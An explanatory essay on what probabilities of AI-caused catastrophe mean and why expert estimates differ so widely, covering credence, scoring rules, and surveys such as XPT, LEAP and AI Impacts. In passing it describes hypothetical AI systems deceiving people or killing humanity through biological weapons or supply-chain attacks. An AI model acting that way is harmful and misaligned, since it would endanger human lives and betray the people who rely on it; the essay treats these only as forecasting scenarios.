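# Assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe when expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude

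## What does it mean to give a one-off AI catastrophe a probability?

Many people who study artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. This probability is informally called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) notes that the term typically refers to the probability of human extinction within this century. Published estimates range from below one in a million to near certainty. No such catastrophe has happened yet, and extinction can happen only once, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. What the number means therefore depends on what probabilities are, which is an older philosophical question.

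### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Under the frequency interpretation, the probability of an outcome is the share of cases in which it occurs. This works well for hazards with long records. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, based on data from 1970 to 2007.

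The frequency interpretation of probability has difficulty with single cases. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a coin tossed exactly once has a heads frequency of either 1 or 0, even if the coin is fair. Some frequentists accepted this limit, including Richard von Mises, who built one of the main frequency theories. He held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By that standard, a probability of human extinction from AI would also be meaningless, whether it was 1% or any other value.

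The published estimates make more sense under a second interpretation, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, and "50% heads" describes the person's ignorance of which side is up. Likewise, a 5% credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100 describes how strongly someone believes it will happen, given what they know. Two people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

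Some philosophers hold that evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, whatever anyone believes. The evidence in a criminal case, for example, may point strongly to one suspect even if the police all favour another. If these philosophers are right, there is a correct probability of an AI catastrophe given present evidence, and when two experts with the same evidence give different numbers, at least one is wrong. But nobody has a formula for calculating the correct probability in a case like this.

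A credence can still be useful in practice. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined it as the price a person considers fair for a bet. Someone whose credence in an event is 5% regards five cents as fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if humans go extinct, so the usual solution is to ask what price a person thinks fair, whether or not they ever place the bet.

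People's choices also reveal their credences. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who founded the modern theory of credence, observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. Suppose a precaution is certain to prevent some harm and costs a thousandth as much as the harm would. Someone who weighs harms by their probability will pay for the precaution if their credence in the harm is 1%, but not if it is 0.01%. So it matters a good deal which number is more accurate, even if no one will ever settle the bet.

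A person's credences also have to be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells that person a ticket on each, for $1.02 in total. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins, and exactly one will win, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. They call credences coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which rules out a Dutch book against the person who holds them.

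We can check probabilities for a one-off catastrophe for coherence whether or not the catastrophe happens. *The Dutch Book Arguments* uses sea levels as an example. Nobody should be more confident of a rise above two metres in the next century than of a rise above one metre, because any rise above two metres is also a rise above one. Similarly, nobody should think human extinction from AI is more likely by 2050 than by 2100, or that extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from any cause at all.

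Coherence is a weak test, though. It can catch inconsistencies in one person's probabilities, but a person who puts AI extinction at one in a million and a person who puts it at 99% can both pass. Bayesians treat probability as credence and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and the most permissive of them require only coherence and that rule.

### Odds, calibration and scoring rules

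Even if these probabilities are only beliefs, one reason to state them as numbers is that numbers are less ambiguous than words. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote that it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than they thought, and the general who wrote the report later blamed his own wording.

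It helps to express very small or very large probabilities as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% look close, but their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, which differ by about an order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

Odds also make the effect of evidence easy to see. The rule for learning from evidence, in this form, is

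new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Agreement about new evidence does not by itself close the gap between people who start with different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 0.01%, and both judge a piece of evidence to be ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first moves to odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%, and the second to 10 to 9,999, or about 0.1%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 100.

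Grading a forecaster requires knowing the outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 30% of the days that got a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast of a single event. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

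Scoring rules grade each forecast separately, and they reward a forecaster for telling the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Some writers add the same term for the event not happening, which doubles every score. Mellers and colleagues write out this two-term sum for a worked example, but the values they print are those of the one-term version.)

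The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better. The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 90% to sound decisive.

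The Brier and logarithmic rules treat rare events differently. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the event does not happen, both get almost perfect scores under either rule. If it does happen, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and almost 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic rule can therefore severely penalize a forecaster for calling a real danger negligible, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% would be infinite. If the event is human extinction, however, nobody would be alive to calculate these penalties.

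### Which event, by when, and on what condition

People who give different numbers are often answering different questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-run threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the participants as specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on short-range questions.

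The tournament covered two outcomes. An AI catastrophe was an AI-caused event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. AI extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people.

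Existential catastrophe is a wider idea than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* made the term familiar, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction and any future in which humanity survives but is permanently stuck in a drastically worse condition, even if no one is killed. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity need not be existential if the survivors recovered.

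Ord's definition is hard to turn into a question with a checkable answer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the tournament by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed beyond recovery. Collapse meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. One of the organisers, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jhrosenberg, said they had wanted to stay closer to Ord but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia". The study's definition is therefore narrower than Ord's. A future in which AI systems permanently hold power over several billion living people could count as an existential catastrophe for Ord, but not in the study.

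Deadlines matter as much as events. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters:

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The largest figure here is about 21,000 times the smallest, and all six come from the same group in the same exercise. Someone who compared the group's 2030 extinction figure with another person's estimate for catastrophe by 2100 would find a gap of four orders of magnitude even if the group and that person agreed.

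People who disagree sharply about AI risk this century can give much closer estimates when asked about a still longer horizon and a broader set of harms. The follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics gave serious harm from AI a substantial probability, but mostly expected it later and in forms short of extinction.

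Finally, an estimate may be conditional, which means it gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance if human-level AI arrives by 2070, gives that arrival a 20% chance, and sees no danger otherwise has an unconditional credence in extinction of 0.2%. Both numbers are accurate statements of the same view. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Their unconditional median had been 0.225%.

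Even the wording of the condition affects the estimate. The specialists' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% assuming artificial general intelligence but 3% assuming "transformative AI", two phrases most readers would have taken for synonyms. The survey defined the first as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly, and the second as a year in which world output passes 115% of its previous peak. Only 23 specialists answered, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

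The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the panel's questions include conditions, in the form of scenarios of slower or faster AI progress. An early report from the panel gave 23% as the probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best match to events. That expected share is not the probability that the scenario will occur. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

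### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Two estimates can specify the same event, deadline and condition and still differ in what they are based on. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people can work out the probability, either from the structure of a game or from records. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share of them will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases with no such basis, because the situation is too unlike others to be grouped with them. By his definition, AI catastrophe is a matter of uncertainty, although writers on the subject nearly always follow common usage and say "AI risk".

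Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" used two urns to show that people treat known and unknown odds differently. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A player wins a prize for drawing a colour named in advance. There is no reason to think either colour is more common in the second urn, so a credence of 50% in red seems right for both. Yet many people would rather draw from the first, whichever colour wins.

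No single set of credences can explain that preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins acts as though red had less than a 50% chance in the second. Preferring the first urn when black wins implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg was challenging, regarded such choices as errors to correct on reflection. Ellsberg thought they were a reasonable response to what he called ambiguity, meaning that the information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting.

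A probability alone doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose one urn is known to contain half red balls, another contains an unknown mixture, and someone's credence in drawing red is 50% for both. They draw ten balls from each urn, putting each one back, and get nine reds both times. Their credence in red on the next draw stays at 50% for the first urn, because they already knew its contents. For the second, it should rise to about 83% if they began by treating every mixture as equally likely.

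People also disagree about what kind of process would determine whether an AI catastrophe happens. In 2003, Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results or the probabilities to put into it. Rosenberg and colleagues found something close to this in their follow-up study. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Someone could reach 5% from either starting point, or by compromising between them, and readers could not tell which from the figure alone. That is one argument for stating a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

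## How far apart are the published estimates?

The 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), is still one of the most detailed sources of estimates. It ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Others worked on nuclear weapons or on existential risk in general. Participants revised their forecasts in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments.

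The AI experts gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters, whose medians for 2100 were 0.38% for AI extinction and 2.13% for AI catastrophe. The two groups were further apart on earlier deadlines:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: AI experts' median | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Multiple of the superforecasters' median | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| AI extinction: AI experts' median | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
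| Multiple of the superforecasters' median | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Anyone who quotes only the figures for 2100 therefore understates how much the two groups disagreed.

Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, they used "reciprocal scoring" for deadlines after 2030. Participants also predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters, and scored better the closer they came. Those who did best at this tended to give lower risks. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

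### The spread within each group

The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians differed by a factor of eight, but the individual answers, which the institute published, differed far more within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, even leaving out the people who answered exactly zero. Among the 29 AI experts who answered, two gave extremely low figures, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten.

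The distance from highest to lowest depends on just two people, and the lowest answers may not be meant as precise estimates. Someone who writes "one in a trillion" may only mean that the danger is negligible. Leaving out the highest 5% and lowest 5% of answers gives a more reliable measure. For superforecasters and experts together, the remaining estimates of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 still ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000. This range also excludes seven people who answered zero.

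As with the medians, the spread was wider for earlier deadlines. The AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in existential risk agreed most closely of any group on 2100, with answers that varied by only one or two orders of magnitude, but they too differed widely on 2030.

### Newer surveys of experts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its ninth set of questions. The questions on AI catastrophe used almost the same definition as the tournament, but this time forecasters gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

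With slow progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in the rapid scenario, so AI accounted for most of the risk they saw.

The panel gave 10% by 2100 assuming rapid progress, slightly lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. The two panels had different members, and the 12% came from only 30 people, so the difference is not good evidence that experts have become less worried.

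The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question had no deadline, and because it included disempowerment, a respondent could give a high probability while expecting everyone to survive.

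AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. That question drew 1,489 answers, and roughly a tenth of the people contacted took part in the survey. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, with some as high as 100%, according to *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by the commentator Hanania.

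A rise in the median from 5% to 10% may not reflect a large change of opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a modest share of respondents change their answers. Wording can have the same effect. AI Impacts worded the extinction question four ways in its 2023 survey, and DailyAI reports that the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. If 51.4% gave at least 10%, the median for that version was already 10% or higher in 2023.

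Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts framed its survey question. Other critics doubt that building AI systems gives anyone special knowledge of whether humanity will survive them. The researcher who leads AI Impacts' surveys replies in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. Even if the method is sound, it can only establish what AI researchers believe.

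### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The gap between 5% and 16.2% on a single question comes from how the answers are distributed. Probabilities can't go below zero, so answers from people who think the risk is small cluster near the bottom of the scale, while answers from people who are worried spread over the rest of it.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The two highest answers account for almost three quarters of the mean. If the researcher at 0.1% changed their answer to one in a billion, the median would stay at 5% and the mean would fall by about 0.01 percentage points.

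The mean therefore depends heavily on how worried the most worried people are, but the median does not. Neither would change much if every sceptic became a thousand times more sceptical. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median can also make two groups with identical opinions appear to differ threefold.

### Two estimates of serious harm by about 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years, dividing their probability for each among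 five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

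These numbers don't necessarily conflict with the LEAP experts' 0.08% to 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, because LEAP's definition of catastrophe is much narrower. It requires more than 800 million deaths, about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and doesn't count financial losses.

A closer comparison uses another LEAP question, on whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put this at 62%. Supposing that such an event does happen, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives

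0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%.

This is only approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of everyone's own products.

LEAP's 16% is lower than the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, even though the LEAP event should be easier to reach than the Delphi study's catastrophic level. The two have the same financial threshold, but the Delphi study requires 20,000 times as many deaths, so nearly any event that killed a million people through AI would also count for LEAP. If both panels thought alike, LEAP's figure would be higher than the Delphi study's for any single risk.

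The gap widens once all 18 risks are taken together. Saeri and colleagues' results imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome, on the panel's average view, is no lower than 21.5%. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap, and one disaster could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability, and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

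Several differences between the studies could account for this even if their participants agree about the future. The LEAP question concerned an event, whereas the Delphi study included harms such as unemployment and environmental damage, which can build up over years. The money threshold is also much easier to reach when losses accumulate. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although not all of that crime involves AI. Only the Delphi study counted intangible harm. Its percentages are means, while LEAP's are medians. Its participants also rated the risks in which they had expertise, so the people assessing each risk had often chosen to work on it.

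Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. They also report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the panel's average of 21.5%. The interval reflects how much that average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, so it doesn't mean that most experts' answers fell within it.

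### Who gets asked

Some of the highest figures come from groups whose members were likely to be worried already. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

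The organisers acknowledged that this group probably leaned towards people who already considered the risks serious enough to work on. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million would have little reason to spend a career preventing it, or to attend. The question behind the 25% also did not mention AI and included disempowerment, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction from AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself.

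*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two polls of a self-selected audience, the people at a March 2026 Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The polls adapted the AI Impacts question and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both polls, the median answer was in the 40–60% band before the talk and the 60–80% band afterwards, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in 2023.

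The assumption about unimpeded companies probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. But Kestin and Soares themselves name self-selection as a likely reason for the difference. Their lowest band was "under 5%", so the results also can't distinguish someone at 4% from someone at one in a billion.

Researchers' public statements are an even less systematic sample. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave that timeframe correctly in its text, but the summary at the top changed it to "this decade", which has only a few years left. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly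 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Irving spoke in a series of interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade Research, which organised the interviews, found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. SMARTmania notes that those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

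A list of published estimates is also likely to leave out many of the people who think the risk is tiny, because sceptics are often unwilling to give a number. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, has declined to give one, saying only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. David Thorstad, another sceptic, gave a figure when pressed in 2021, putting the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%.

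### What people still disagree about

The main results differ in almost every respect that could affect an answer:

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe, slow or rapid progress | 2100 | Medians 2% and 10% |
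| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Delphi experts | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | Highest mean for one risk 21.5% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |

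The 0.38% and 25% estimates come from different groups, and the 25% estimate covers a wider event than AI extinction. Nobody asked both groups both questions, so we can't calculate how much each difference contributes to the gap, and the gap doesn't measure how much people disagree about AI extinction.

The tournament is a fairer comparison because everyone answered the same question at the same time, so different definitions or deadlines can't explain the factor of eight between its medians or the much larger spread among individuals. Nor can they explain the gap in the institute's follow-up study, where the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'.

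Most of the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the tournament comes from disagreement about what would happen once powerful AI existed, rather than how soon it would arrive. Among participants who answered the survey after the tournament, the experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters'. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the experts still gave a median for human extinction six times the superforecasters', though only 23 experts answered.

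The gap also depends on how much harm the question specifies. On LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among members of the public. So superforecasters do not always give AI harm a lower probability than experts do.

In the tournament teams' written explanations, those who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who were more worried cited many possible methods, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. LEAP's forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures before an AI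 catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

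## Why is a gut feeling about these risks hard to calibrate?

Someone who has weighed all these arguments still has to turn them into a number, usually by intuition. Intuitions about probability can become accurate with practice, but nobody can practise on AI catastrophes the way weather forecasters practise on rain. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained and can adjust their later forecasts.

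Even for less extreme events, feedback can take decades. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, on matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons. This was possible only because people had made the forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Most forecasting research concerns questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director. Many estimates of AI extinction are far below that range.

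### How much evidence a small probability needs

Suppose someone claims that a hazard has less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any one trial. One trial without a disaster is hardly evidence for this, since a hazard with a 10% chance would also pass nine times out of ten. To rule out a probability of p with 95% confidence takes a run of n uneventful trials so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the probability really were p:

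(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, you need 299 independent trials if its probability is 1% per trial, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and nearly 300,000 if it is 0.001%. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability.

The trials must also be independent and carry the same risk. Years of AI development meet neither condition, because each year's systems build on the last and are more capable. Even if they met both, it would take three centuries without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of 1%, and a risk of that size would add up to more than 50% by 2100. A forecaster could instead list 300 unrelated events that they consider less than 1% likely and see whether any happen. But that would test their judgement of unlikely events in general, which may not carry over to AI.

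Forecasting tournaments give people little reason to work out whether a catastrophe has a 1% or a 0.001% chance, because the two forecasts score almost the same if it doesn't happen. The 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the 0.001% forecast gets almost exactly zero, although one probability is a thousand times the other. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who says 71% instead of 70% for something that does happen improves their score by 0.0059, about 59 times as much. Even under the logarithmic rule, the extra percentage point improves the score slightly more (0.014 against 0.010).

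Scoring forecasts of extinction can encourage people to report lower probabilities than they believe. Forecasts can only be scored if humanity survives, because nobody would be left to score them otherwise, and if humanity survives, a forecast of 0% scores best. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that some people have joked about betting low on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for this reason.

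### Percentages and odds

Without feedback to correct them, people can give answers that depend heavily on the form of the question. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to the institute's Bridget Williams. When asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

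In a follow-up survey, the institute asked respondents from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. It also gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the first survey. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

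The respondents' views about relative risk changed much less. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. They seem to have had some opinion about AI's share of the extinction risk but hardly any about the size of that risk.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear which of them mattered. A percentage sign may make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, whereas they mostly see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. The examples may also have anchored people's estimates, pulling them towards the numbers shown, and both medians were fairly close to the figure for the newborn president. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the same examples with percentages, or by using the "1-in-X" format with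 only common events as examples.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood the scale. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends stating a probability in several formats, such as a percentage and the number of people affected out of every 100. A forecaster could write an estimate in two formats and reconsider it if one feels more plausible than the other.

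It is unclear whether experts would be as easily swayed. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect would still matter. Even a 100-fold drop from using the odds format would lower the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.03%.

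AI Impacts tried four wordings on AI researchers in 2023, and the choice of wording had a fairly modest effect on their answers. But all four wordings asked for percentages, so the results don't show how the same researchers would answer in odds. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun testing framing in its LEAP surveys.

### Biases in both directions

People tend to ignore very unlikely events in most situations but give them too much weight once someone asks about them, according to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. In the classic source for this, a 1979 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a certain 5 Israeli pounds and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000. The two are worth the same on average, but 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for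 certain. Both choices make sense if a 0.1% chance feels larger than it is.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that people pay little attention to differences between tiny probabilities. In their experiments, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 pounds to a 45% chance of 6,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% preferred the 6,000, although the smaller prize was still twice as likely. The participants knew the probabilities, so the results concern how people weigh small chances rather than how they estimate them. The same tendencies could lead someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe to treat the risk as zero, and someone who has just been thinking about it to treat a remote possibility as a serious one.

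*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) cites several studies in which people overestimated the probability of rare events. One reason is that errors near the bottom of the scale have much more room to go up than down. Someone whose considered view would be 0.1% might carelessly answer 1% or 5%, but could not go below 0%. These errors push the average estimate of a small risk upwards.

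Availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, can make a risk seem either more or less likely than it is. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, is more common as the first letter of an English word or the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that begin with a given letter. In a similar error, most participants in a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. An AI catastrophe may seem remote because nobody can remember one, or likely because many people have seen one in a film.

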